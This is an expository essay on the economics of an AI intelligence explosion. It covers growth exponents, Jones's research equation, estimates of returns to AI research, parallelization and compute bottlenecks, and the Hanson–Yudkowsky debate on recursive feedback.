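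Hanson's explanation was that a good tool takes thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He doubted that a demonstration of modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He then asked why a small team of AI minds should do any better.

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's project was not recursive enough. A word processor makes it easier to move text around, but most of the work of writing is thinking of good sentences and arguments. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much effort writers spend struggling with a typewriter, a tool he expected to make them 20% more productive would make them only 2% more productive. Yudkowsky said the result might have been very different if each click of the mouse had raised the user's IQ by one point.

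The small size of Engelbart's team also limited its progress, because the team relied on chips, programming languages and ideas from thousands of people elsewhere. If a team produces 1% of the progress it depends on, a tool that makes the team 50% more productive speeds up that progress by only 0.5%. Selling the tool to everyone would help others too, but the team would not gain an advantage over its customers.

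The two explanations are compatible, and one case of a team losing its funding isn't enough to tell which mattered more. Both imply that Engelbart's team depended on far more work than it could do itself. Yudkowsky thought an AI might escape this limit by taking over the work that outsiders had done. Hanson expected an AI to need the same mass of small insights, and saw no reason why it would find them quickly on its own.

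### Are faster chips already speeding up chip design?

Moore's Law seems a better case for feedback, because the whole chip industry uses its own products. Tim Tyler, a frequent commenter on the debate, argued that this already made chip progress recursive. If engineers' output rose in proportion to the speed of their computers, each doubling in speed would double the rate at which they made computers faster. Progress would then be exponential, as Moore's Law describes. But an exponential curve can have other causes, such as a growing number of researchers.

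In 2008, Yudkowsky tried to gauge how strong the feedback was by imagining that Intel's engineers had computers from a different date. He asked how much they would slow down with only computers from 1998, and how much they would speed up with computers from 2018, sealed so that the engineers could not learn how they worked. If design speed depended entirely on computing power, the 2018 computers might cut the time chips took to double in speed from 18 months to 1.8. Yudkowsky thought this effect was far too large. He guessed 17 months with the 2018 computers and 19 with the 1998 ones, because he believed that Intel spent much more on salaries and factories than on computing. He admitted that he had never worked at Intel and invited anyone who had to correct him.

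One reader objected that engineers have to design and simulate modern chips on computers because the chips contain so many transistors, and that machines from 1998 could not simulate the newest designs. Yudkowsky replied that Intel could link many old machines together for a small part of its budget.

A commenter called Jed gave a more detailed answer. He said he had spent two years in the part of Intel that develops manufacturing processes, though he had never designed a process himself. The speed of a chip depends on its slowest electrical paths, which engineers find by simulating the chip's physics. Better simulations let them leave smaller safety margins. He said that linking many old machines together would not generally have replaced faster ones, because few people could write software that ran well on many processors.

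Jed estimated that chip design time would fall roughly in proportion to the growth in computing power, so computers from ten years ahead would make design cycles hundreds of times faster. But he cautiously assumed that they would not speed up the development of manufacturing processes, since that requires many physical experiments. Because the manufacturing process limits how many transistors fit on a chip, Intel could have tried far more designs, including much stranger ones, but it could not have put more transistors on each chip. With computers hundreds of times slower, engineers would have had to be much more cautious, and new designs would have appeared much more slowly.

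Yudkowsky thanked him and said he hadn't known that Intel relied so heavily on physics simulations. This account comes from one person, identified only by a first name, and his figures are guesses. Even so, it makes Yudkowsky's estimate look too low for chip design, but possibly about right for manufacturing.

Jed also said that design cycles had stayed about the same length while chips became hundreds of times more complex, and that the extra computing power had gone into handling the extra complexity. If so, modern computers were needed to maintain the pace of progress but did not increase it. This is consistent with the reader's claim that modern chips need modern computers.

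Tyler thought the test was too narrow. He accepted that faster chips had only a small direct effect inside Intel, but said they also help the people who write its software and make its other equipment. Nobody knows what would have happened if the whole world had been given computers from 2018, which is what one would need to know to measure this wider effect.

### Engineers who run on their own chips

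Yudkowsky then asked what would happen if the engineers were software copies of human minds running on the chips they designed. The engineers would think faster with each new generation of chips. He assumed that the rest of the economy ran on the same chips and robots sped up equally, so the engineers would not have to wait for customers or equipment.

As in Solomonoff's example, each doubling then takes half as long by an outside calendar as the one before: 18 months, then 9, then 4.5, and 36 months for the whole endless series. If the engineers could move to faster chips continuously, it would take only about 26. For the continuous case, Yudkowsky measured time in units that make the speed of computers e^t, where t is the time that human engineers have spent on research. For engineers running on the chips, he replaced t with y, the time that they themselves experience. Since y grows at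 the speed of the computers,

dy/dt = e^y, which gives y = −ln(C − t).

C is a constant set by the starting speed, and y becomes infinite when t reaches C.

Yudkowsky did not expect infinite computing power, and the rule still applies if chip progress stalls. Suppose the engineers begin in 2008 and make no progress between 2020 and 2030 by their own calendar. By 2020 they have completed eight doublings and run 256 times as fast as people, so the ten-year stall lasts about two weeks to an outside observer.

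The equation also shows why Yudkowsky distrusted extrapolation. Moore's Law might depend on calendar time or on how much time engineers spend working. As long as all engineers are human, the two rise together, so past data fit both explanations equally well. But the explanations would give very different forecasts if engineers thought faster each year. Yudkowsky preferred the one based on engineers' working time, because research causes progress rather than the mere passage of time.

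He called the story unrealistic and thought it left out the most interesting possibility, that the new minds would be cleverer as well as faster. Hanson called the model "extremely stark" and said it lacked standard features of even the simplest growth models. Economists normally include several inputs, such as labour and capital, which can grow at different rates. Yudkowsky's version speeds up everything at once, and his result depends on that assumption. Another reader pointed out that chip factories are very expensive, so faster design work would help Intel only up to a point.

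Hanson also objected to the word "recursive". If it means that growth accelerates, calling the engineers' loop recursive assumes the conclusion. If it means only that several things help each other grow, history is full of such loops that never accelerated growth. Yudkowsky replied that the useful question was whether extra computing power would speed up research tremendously or only by a small fraction. Hanson did not see how to make that distinction in a realistic model.

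We can make the question more precise by comparing how much the same increase in computing power speeds up progress in different cases. Ten years of doubling every 18 months makes computers about 100 times faster. Yudkowsky guesses that this would shorten Intel's doubling time from 18 months to 17, which speeds up its progress by only about 6%. If the engineers ran on their own chips, it would speed up their progress 100 times. An AI that helped design the chips it ran on would fall somewhere between the two, depending on how much of the work it did and how much still had to wait for people and factories.

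## When feedback changes the shape of growth

Faster chips helped Intel's human engineers only a little, while Yudkowsky's imaginary engineers, who ran on the chips they designed, got the full benefit. AI research falls somewhere between these cases. A standard equation from growth economics gives the conditions under which its feedback makes each doubling faster than the last. The doublings can still get slower even if AI systems do all the research.

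### The growth exponent

Let A be the level of some technology, and suppose that the number of points it gains in a year is

yearly gain in A = c × A^r,

where c is a constant. The power r is the *growth exponent*. If r is 0, A gains the same number of points every year. If r is 1, the gain is proportional to A, and growth is exponential. Von Foerster's rule for population has the same form, but uses percentages instead of points, so r is his B plus 1. Roodman's estimate of 0.55 for world output therefore corresponds to an r of 1.55.

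The value of r determines how doubling times change. The climb from 200 to 400 covers twice as many points as the climb from 100 to 200, but A is twice as high at each corresponding stage, so it rises 2^r times as fast. The later doubling therefore takes 2/2^r, or 2^(1−r), times as long. At an r of 0.8, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the one before, and at 1.5 it takes about 29% less time. In the table, the first doubling always takes 12 months.

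| r | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17 months | 48 months | 272 months | 75 years |
| 0.8 | 13.8 months | 20.9 months | 41.8 months | 20 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 10.4 months | 6.9 months | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 1.5 | 8.5 months | 3 months | 16 days | 3.3 years |

The formula reaches infinity after about 41 months with an r of 1.5, and after nearly eight years with an r of 1.2. The second doubling takes only about three months longer with an r of 0.8 than with an r of 1.2, a difference that could easily be measurement error, but the tenth doubling takes twelve times as long.

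This threshold is much harder to pass than the one for Fermi's pile, which only needed a multiplication factor k above 1. If k is constant and above 1, and the rounds are equally long, growth is exponential and r is only 1. When r is below 1, k can still stay above 1 for ever while the doublings get slower. For example, an index that goes 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 gains 3 points, then 5, 7 and 9. Each gain leads to a larger one, so k is always above 1, but r is 0.5 and each doubling takes 41% longer than the one before.

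### Jones's equation

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for the growth of technology that many later models of AI research have used. In the notation that Ord uses, it is

Ȧ = δ L^λ A^(1−β).

- Ȧ is how fast technology improves, in points per year.
- L is the number of researchers.
- δ (delta) is how productive each researcher is.
- λ (lambda), which is at most 1, measures how much extra researchers help. Doubling their number multiplies the speed of progress by 2^λ. At a λ of 1 progress is twice as fast, but at 0.5 it is only 41% faster, because researchers duplicate each other's work and take time to coordinate.
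- β (beta), which is above 0, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With the same researchers, each doubling of A divides the percentage growth rate by 2^β.

If the number of researchers stays the same, r is 1 − β, which is always below 1. A fixed research staff therefore cannot sustain even exponential growth. For growth to stay steady, the number of researchers has to rise fast enough to satisfy

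λ × growth rate of L = β × growth rate of A.

Jones suggested that technology had supported a growing population, which supplied the extra researchers needed as invention became harder. Adding this rising difficulty to Kremer's loop between population and technology produces steady growth instead of acceleration.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Jones, Nicholas Bloom, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb concluded that research effort has to keep rising just to hold progress steady. Their best-known case is Moore's Law. Research productivity there fell eighteen-fold from 1971 to 2014, so to keep chip density doubling on schedule, the industry had to double its research effort about every ten years, or once for every five doublings in density.

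If λ is 1, these figures imply that β is about 0.2. If the industry had kept its research staff at its 1971 size, r would have been 0.8 and each doubling would have taken 15% longer than the last. By 2014 chips would have gone through about 10 doublings instead of 21, improving roughly a thousandfold instead of two-millionfold.

### Putting AI in the researchers' place

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research, and let A measure how efficiently they use computing power. If better software halves the computing power needed to run one AI researcher, the same computers can run twice as many. The number of researchers is then

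L = C × A,

where C is the computing power available for research. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

Ȧ = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β).

If C stays fixed, the growth exponent is r = 1 + λ − β. It was 1 − β for a fixed human staff, so replacing people with AI adds λ. Ideas are as hard to find as before, and extra researchers get in each other's way just as much. The only difference is that better technology now increases the number of researchers.

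| λ | β | r, fixed human staff | r, AI researchers | Next doubling, human staff | Next doubling, AI researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 52% longer | 15% longer |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 41% longer | the same |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 15% longer | 29% shorter |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 15% longer | 43% shorter |

Growth accelerates only if λ is greater than β, so Good's "unquestionably" does not follow from his definition. A machine may be better than any person at designing machines, and its successors may be better still, but each doubling can take longer than the last if the problems get harder quickly enough. Chalmers's proportionality thesis assumes this does not happen.

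An r below 1 could still bring enormous change. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, expect that AI companies would soon be able to run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human researchers. Suppose that the number of researchers rises a thousandfold overnight, that λ is 0.4 and β is 0.6, and that efficiency had been doubling once a year. Progress immediately becomes about 16 times as fast, and the next doubling takes 23 days. Each later doubling takes 15% longer than the one before, and after 20 of them the pace is back to one a year. By then efficiency has risen a millionfold in a little over six years, even though the feedback was always too weak to sustain itself.

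Growth in the wider economy could also speed up without any acceleration in research. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews models in which machines do essentially all work. It finds that automating production alone, so that machines can make more machines, would raise the growth rate dramatically. Automating research as well would make the change faster, but automating research alone might not be enough. The growth exponent for AI software can therefore differ from the one for the whole economy.

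### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers usually estimate the ratio λ/β, because λ and β are hard to measure separately. In Jones's equation, if growth is steady, this ratio equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. The ratio is then the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of effort, which is about five for chips.

Some writers call this ratio r. It differs from the growth exponent, although both are above 1 in exactly the same cases, when λ is greater than β. A ratio of 2 could mean a λ of 1 and a β of 0.5, which gives a growth exponent of 1.5 and makes each doubling 29% shorter than the last. It could also mean a λ of 0.2 and a β of 0.1, which gives an exponent of 1.1 and makes each doubling only 7% shorter. An estimate of the ratio can therefore suggest whether progress would accelerate, but not how sharply.

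For the speed of AI software progress, Eth and Davidson cite an estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation, that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every 8 months from 2012 to 2023, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. This leaves out improvements made after the main training. An informal analysis found that the cost of running language models of equal quality had halved every 3.6 months, but this figure includes cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Eth and Davidson settled on an estimate that efficiency doubles about every 6 months. The ratio is above 1 as long as research effort takes longer than that to double. They measured effort by the number of human researchers and concluded that software had probably improved faster than effort had grown.

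The answer depends heavily on what counts as effort. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) first measured effort by the number of published papers. Their central estimates of the ratio were above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models, but the ranges were wide and overlapped substantially. They then measured effort by OpenAI's staff numbers and spending on computing power since late 2022. The table converts their growth rates into doubling times and ratios, with software efficiency doubling every 7.6 months.

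| What counts as research effort | Doubling time of effort | λ/β |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's staff | 9.8 months | 1.3 |
| OpenAI's computing power | 6.4 months | 0.85 |
| Both, with computing power given two-thirds of the weight | 7.2 months | 0.96 |

So the same company over the same years can fall on either side of the threshold. Even the combined figure is too high for a feedback loop that adds AI researchers but no computing power. Ho and Whitfill calculate that fixed computing power would cut the ratio to about a third of its value, which puts all of their estimates below 1. That correction assumes extra researchers can partly make up for scarce computing power.

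Other errors may push the estimates up or down. OpenAI's researchers also use ideas from universities, where effort has probably grown more slowly than at AI companies. Including universities would lower the estimated growth of effort and raise the ratio. For output, the only available figure is an average rate of software progress, so the calculation assumes that progress has been steady. Ho and Whitfill consider the evidence for steady progress weak, and note that models trained to reason at length may have sped progress up.

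In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) turn these uncertain estimates into probabilities. Their simulation gives roughly a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress would happen in one, and about a 20% chance for ten years. It assumes a 60% chance that progress accelerates after full automation, so the results show what follows from that judgement and are not independent evidence for it.

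### How many researchers can work at once

Jones's equation also assumes that doubling the number of researchers always multiplies the speed of progress by the same factor, however many there already are, so with enough researchers there would be no limit to that speed. Ho and Whitfill object that not even infinitely many copies of a brilliant AI researcher could make infinite progress in five minutes, because some experiments have to finish before others can begin.

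Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, adds this limit to the model. In his example, a factory that makes robots cannot double its productivity in ten minutes, however many engineers it has, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. An accurate simulation of the production line would let them run many tests at once. Trammell calls tools like this *parallelization technology*. In AI research, one example is software that divides a project among many AI agents and combines their results.

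The number of useful researchers then depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for using them together. If that technology improves at least as fast as the number of researchers grows, Jones's equation holds. If it improves more slowly, but still faster than technology as a whole, growth explodes later. If it only keeps pace with ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise forever.

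In Trammell's model, a ratio below 1 still rules out an explosion when inputs are fixed, but a ratio above 1 no longer guarantees one. Past growth is little help in predicting whether one would occur, because he thinks research has usually been limited by the number of researchers rather than by ways to use them together. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and the same amount of time, to see when extra agents start to duplicate each other's work. Copies of one model also tend to share blind spots. Trammell suggests that Einstein and Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have.

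### Several loops together

AI researchers could improve more than software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors in which progress in one helps the others. It also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two kinds of feedback together outweigh the diminishing returns to ideas. In a simulation based on recent trends in AI, full automation of software research with only 5% automation in other sectors leads to infinite output within six years.

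This result depends on how much each sector helps the others, which is even harder to measure than the returns to software research alone. But it shows why an estimate of λ/β below 1 for software cannot settle the question. The software loop might die out if computing power is fixed, but computing power also rises if better software leads to better chips and the profits buy more of them.

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about companies that learn from each other. He defines a reproduction number as the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which research gets harder. If it is above 1, small gains in research ability grow from one development cycle to the next. In Jones's equation with AI researchers, it equals λ/β. Suppose that two equally advanced companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 alone, and that learning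 from the other's discoveries adds 0.4. Neither would sustain acceleration alone, but together they would, because their reproduction number would be 1.1. Burtsev notes that Cunningham and colleagues independently derived a closely related threshold.

In Burtsev's basic model, more money or staff speeds up progress without changing the reproduction number. A company can therefore progress very quickly without self-sustaining acceleration, and a company that has just passed the threshold may see no obvious change for some time. He also allows research to get harder as an approach runs out of improvements, so an explosive period can end by itself.

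Acceleration looks more likely if hardware improves too. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives a chance of about 50% that the software loop could sustain acceleration by itself. The estimates rise to about 65% for better chip technology and 80% for making more chips, both of which need factories. These figures are the research group's judgements.

### Faster than exponential without reaching infinity

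In the equation with A^r, any r above 1 makes A reach infinity at a finite date. On a graph, that date is a vertical asymptote, a line that the curve approaches but never crosses. Ord shows that growth can accelerate without reaching infinity at a finite date. Suppose that each AI researcher's contribution rises with the logarithm of the number of researchers, because they learn a little from each other. The yearly gain is then proportional to A × log A. An index growing this way might go from 10 to 100, then 10,000, then 100 million, at equal intervals. Its percentage growth rate eventually passes any fixed limit, but the index is finite on every date. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, who did much to popularise the idea of a technological singularity, preferred this form because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

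This is a narrow exception among smooth curves, but it becomes the normal case once the model includes the time a feedback loop takes. Ord calls this time the *generation time*. For an AI company, it might be the time from one model to the successor it helps build.

Suppose A starts at 1 and each round adds A². If the feedback were continuous, A would reach infinity within the length of a single round. In separate rounds, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442 and then about 10 trillion. If each round takes six months, that growth takes three years. A always remains finite, because only a finite number of rounds fits into any period and each adds a finite amount.

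Now suppose each round adds just 1 point but takes half as long as the one before: six months, then three, then six weeks. Infinitely many rounds fit into a year, so the total gain reaches infinity by the end of it. Ord proves that growth in such a model reaches infinity at a finite date only if the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. Even much larger gains per round cannot make up for rounds that shorten too slowly.

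A generation time that approaches zero is not enough to make A infinite in a finite time. If the first round takes six months and later rounds take a half, a third, a quarter of that time, and so on, their total length grows without limit. After ten years there would have been about 270 million rounds, the latest lasting less than a tenth of a second, and A would still be finite.

A rising growth rate is therefore poor evidence that growth is heading for infinity. Ord describes a measure of AI that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If this pattern continued, the measure would rise about 310-fold in a year but never reach infinity. A few years of data also cannot show whether an explosion will happen, because that depends on how the process behaves far beyond the observed range. An estimated r above 1 is some evidence for an explosion, but Ord recommends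 also tracking how long each loop takes.

### What A measures

The growth exponent also depends on how researchers measure progress. Chess programs have improved at a roughly constant rate in Elo points, the standard rating for players. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. The exponent r is 0 on the Elo scale and 1 on the odds scale.

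Efficiency avoids part of this problem, because doubling it lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. But a population explosion among AI researchers is different from an intelligence explosion. Ho and Whitfill point out that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that could barely hold a conversation, would arguably have little effect on the world. Nobody knows how many ordinary researchers one twice as intelligent would be worth, or even what "twice as intelligent" means. Ord treats the efficiency model as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making themselves more intelligent whenever that was the better choice.

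Some measures could reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. If an AI system stops making mistakes on one kind of task, its average time between failures on that kind of task becomes infinite, even though its success rate has only reached 100% and it may still be poor at everything else.

### A floor on the time per round

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but such changes soon run out if the model stays the same. A better method for the main stage of training takes months to develop and use, and a successor to the most advanced chip-making machines might take decades.

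Suppose that each round doubles A. The first round takes a year, and each later round is 10% shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of one month. For a little over nine years, growth is faster than exponential, and extrapolating the curve would put A at infinity about ten months later. But once the rounds reach the minimum, A doubles every month, so growth is exponential again, at twelve times the original rate.

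Ord finds it plausible that human researchers produce exponential growth at first, that automation then accelerates growth by shortening the rounds, and that growth settles at a new steady rate once the rounds are as short as possible. In this scenario, A eventually levels off as the possible improvements run out, perhaps because of limits in the chips or the training data rather than in intelligence itself. Even a constant tenfold speed-up, with no change in the form of growth, would bring ten years of progress every year, which Ord considers fast enough to be dangerous.

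## Steps that do not speed up

The main technical argument for continuity is that research has many *bottlenecks*, which are steps or inputs that do not speed up and so limit the speed of the whole process. A bottleneck matters more as everything around it gets faster.

### The arithmetic of partial automation

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, each step has to wait for the one before, and machines make 80 days of the work instant. The other 20 days remain, so the project is five times faster. If f is the fraction of the work that speeds up and m is how many times faster it gets,

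total speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/m).

| Share of the work that speeds up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | no limit |

Automating the first 80% of a project makes it five times faster, and so does going from 95% to 99%. A laboratory could therefore automate most of its work and gain only a modest speedup, then speed up sharply as it automates the last few percent.

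This calculation treats the steps as fixed, but researchers can often use more of one input and less of another. They might spend longer thinking so that they can run fewer experiments. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma). When σ is 0, inputs work only in fixed proportions, as a car needs four wheels and gains nothing from a fifth. When σ is between 0 and 1, more of one input helps a little, but a shortage of another still puts a ceiling on output, which disappears when σ is 1 or above.

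Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some of the economy's tasks while the output of all the others stayed the same. If s is the share of spending that goes to the automated tasks, total output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

| σ | Software (2% of the economy) | Half of all paid work (33%) | Nearly everything (95%) |
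|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.009 | 1.19 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.5 | 20 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.4 | 8,000 |
| 1 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

At their preferred σ of 0.3, free and unlimited software would add less than 1% to output. Automating half of all paid work, which they use as a stand-in for cognitive jobs, would add about 19%. These figures leave out whatever the displaced workers would produce if they moved to the remaining tasks. That extra output could be large, since the fivefold gain in the 100-day project comes entirely from researchers who finish early and start the next project.

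### Why automation has gone with steady growth

Machines have been taking over tasks for two centuries, yet growth in the leading economy has stayed close to 2% a year for most of that time. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, explain how both can be true. In their model, the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is below 1, people do each task until a machine can, and machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year.

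Suppose that 100 workers do 100 tasks and that machines take over 2% of the remaining tasks each year. After 34 years, half the tasks are left for the workers, with two workers on each. After 68 years, a quarter are left, with four workers on each. If output requires all the tasks in fixed proportions and the machines do their tasks fast enough to keep up with the workers, output grows by a steady 2% a year, even though machines end up doing almost all the tasks.

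Machine-made goods become so cheap that people spend a smaller share of their income on them, as has happened with food. This is part of what economists call *Baumol's cost disease*, in which slowly improving sectors take up a growing share of the economy. In the model's simulation, the owners of machines end up with only about a third of all income.

But growth stays steady only if automation proceeds at the right pace and is the only kind of technical progress. When Aghion and colleagues let the machines improve as well, growth usually became uneven, and in one version it kept accelerating. Their model shows only that automation and steady growth can go together for a long time.

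The same reasoning applies to research. A single wave of automation leaves a fixed staff with fewer tasks, which raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate. If the automation continues, Jones's equation with λ at 1 gives

growth rate of A = (growth in researchers + growth from concentrating them on fewer tasks) / β.

If the number of researchers grows by 1% a year and automation adds another 1% a year, technology grows twice as fast as before. The growth rate then stays at this higher level, so growth is still exponential.

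Explosive growth needs stronger conditions. If machines produce all goods and technology keeps improving, the growth rate rises without limit, though output stays finite at every date. If machines also do all the research, output reaches infinity at a finite date as long as β is below 1, which is the condition from the last section with λ = 1. Partial automation can be enough if σ is exactly 1. Jones has since marked a step in the proof of that result as wrong and credits Trammell with a correct one.

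If σ were above 1 in research, growth would explode even without automation, because people could keep building machines. Aghion and colleagues therefore consider a σ below 1 the natural case. This inference is reasonable for the economy as a whole, but it gives little guidance about AI research.

Progress may also remove the remaining human tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research in which better technology shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. If this share halves each time technology doubles, the ceiling on the speed-up rises from 5 to 10, 20 and 40. If tasks must be done in fixed proportions and machines keep up with the tasks assigned to them, the growth exponent is 1 + λ − β, the same as if AI systems did all the research. Growth could then accelerate before automation was complete, but only while the human share kept shrinking.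 The model leaves out any shortage of computing power for training or experiments.

### Jones on weak links

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones calls the tasks that hold back the rest *weak links*. His main example, recounted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), is the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost in 1986 when rubber seals became brittle in the cold and leaked. Jones also observes that people have about 100 million times as much computing power on their desks as in the early 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert.

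In slides for a talk with the same title, Jones gives the example of radiologists. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training them. Since then, both their number and their pay have risen. Jones's explanation is that reading scans is only one of their tasks, so automating it can make the rest of their work more valuable.

He nevertheless thinks that growth could well accelerate and even explode, "but slowly". He bases this view on simulations with Tonetti in which automation produces ideas and ideas make more automation possible. If machines keep improving at the rate they have across American private business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above their old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030, and incomes become infinite around 2060.

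Jones and Tonetti also varied what happens to the last few per cent of tasks. In the slower simulation, for 75 years, an economy that will eventually automate every task grows almost exactly like one that never automates 3% of them, so economic data from those decades would not show which path the economy was on. Growth later explodes in the first economy and slows almost to a halt in the second.

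Their evidence about the past depends on a weak estimate of how many tasks machines had taken over. They got it by asking ChatGPT's research tool and call it a "heroic measurement". On those figures, productivity on any given task has risen at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster for machines than for people. If the true rate of automation was half their estimate, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

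Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), objects that even the faster simulation, in which growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, automates tasks too slowly, and expects growth of at least 30% by then. That is a personal forecast, but it shows how much growth estimates depend on the assumed pace of automation. Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), traces much of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links.

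### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2015) looked for signs of a coming explosion in growth in economic statistics. He argued that the outcome depends on whether information can substitute for ordinary inputs such as labour. If it can, ever cheaper computing should take over a growing share of the economy and raise growth.

If a singularity were approaching, productivity growth should be speeding up, capital's share of income should be heading for 100%, and the prices of capital goods should be falling ever faster. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum post about Nordhaus's work, reports that productivity growth was slowing. According to Futurism, only two of seven indicators pointed towards a singularity. Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near, which the post takes to mean not before 2100.

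Jones and Tonetti put capital's share of income in American private business at 33% in 2000 and 42% in 2023. This rise is in the direction Nordhaus described, but the share is still far from 100%.

Nordhaus's tests are better at describing the present than at giving early warning. In one of Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth accelerates while capital's share of income stays at about 37%. A feedback loop inside a few AI companies could also become strong before it showed up in national statistics. Nordhaus's data come from before language models were useful in research.

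### Computing power for experiments

AI companies test new ideas by training models, so extra researchers may achieve little without extra computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ for these two inputs, using 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If computing power gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily substitute it for researchers should buy much more of it per employee.

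By this measure σ was 2.58, meaning that each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing went with about 2.6% more computing power per employee. An explosion would then be possible whenever λ is greater than β.

But leading models have grown enormously, and an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so Whitfill and Wu repeated the calculation using the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its leading models. This time σ was −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from 0. If σ is 0, a thousand times as many researchers would make no more progress without more of these large experiments. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as technology advances, and in that case human researchers could start one by themselves.

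The two results conflict because they rest on different explanations of why companies spent a growing share of their money on computing. If computing was getting cheaper, the growing share suggests that companies chose to use it in place of staff. If each useful experiment was getting more expensive, it suggests that they were paying more for experiments they could not do without.

We cannot tell from the data which is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, that it was always a third of training computing. As a result, the number of large experiments never changes in their data, and they warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first is fragile too, because calculating the price of computing in a different way reduces it from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold of 1.

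However, a σ just below 1 might not limit research much. Suppose that a company spends half of its research budget on staff. By Jones and Tonetti's formula, an infinite supply of AI researchers with fixed computing power would multiply research effort about 270-fold if σ were 0.89, but would only double it at 0.5 and raise it by 8% at 0.1.

AI researchers might also learn more from each experiment. If a test at a thousandth of full size reliably predicted the full-size result, the same computers could run a thousand times as many tests. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a gain like this speeds up research once but doesn't make an explosion more likely. That would require researchers to keep getting better at learning from small tests. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence on computing power mixed, and argues that fast enough automation could overcome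 the limits set by tasks that are hard to automate.

### Training, data, trials and permission

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds training and data to the list of possible bottlenecks. If a new generation of models takes three months of research and three months of training, instant research would only cut the total from six months to three.

More efficient methods could also shorten the training. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that found ways to cut the training time of language models by 1%. Halving the time would take 69 successive cuts of that size. Companies might also prefer to use the savings to train larger models for just as long.

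Data may run short because language models learn from text that people wrote. Thorstad points out that an AI trained on the whole Library of Congress would learn only what humanity already knows, and that this knowledge "has only taken us so far". But AI systems can produce their own training data wherever a computer can check the answers, as AlphaGo Zero did in Go. A computer can check part of AI research, such as whether a new method trains a small model faster. A sociologist's theory is much harder to check by computer.

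Physical work is harder to speed up. New chips need mines, factories and power stations, and Thorstad thinks it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. Aghion and colleagues note that computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, while power stations have improved only modestly and face limits set by thermodynamics.

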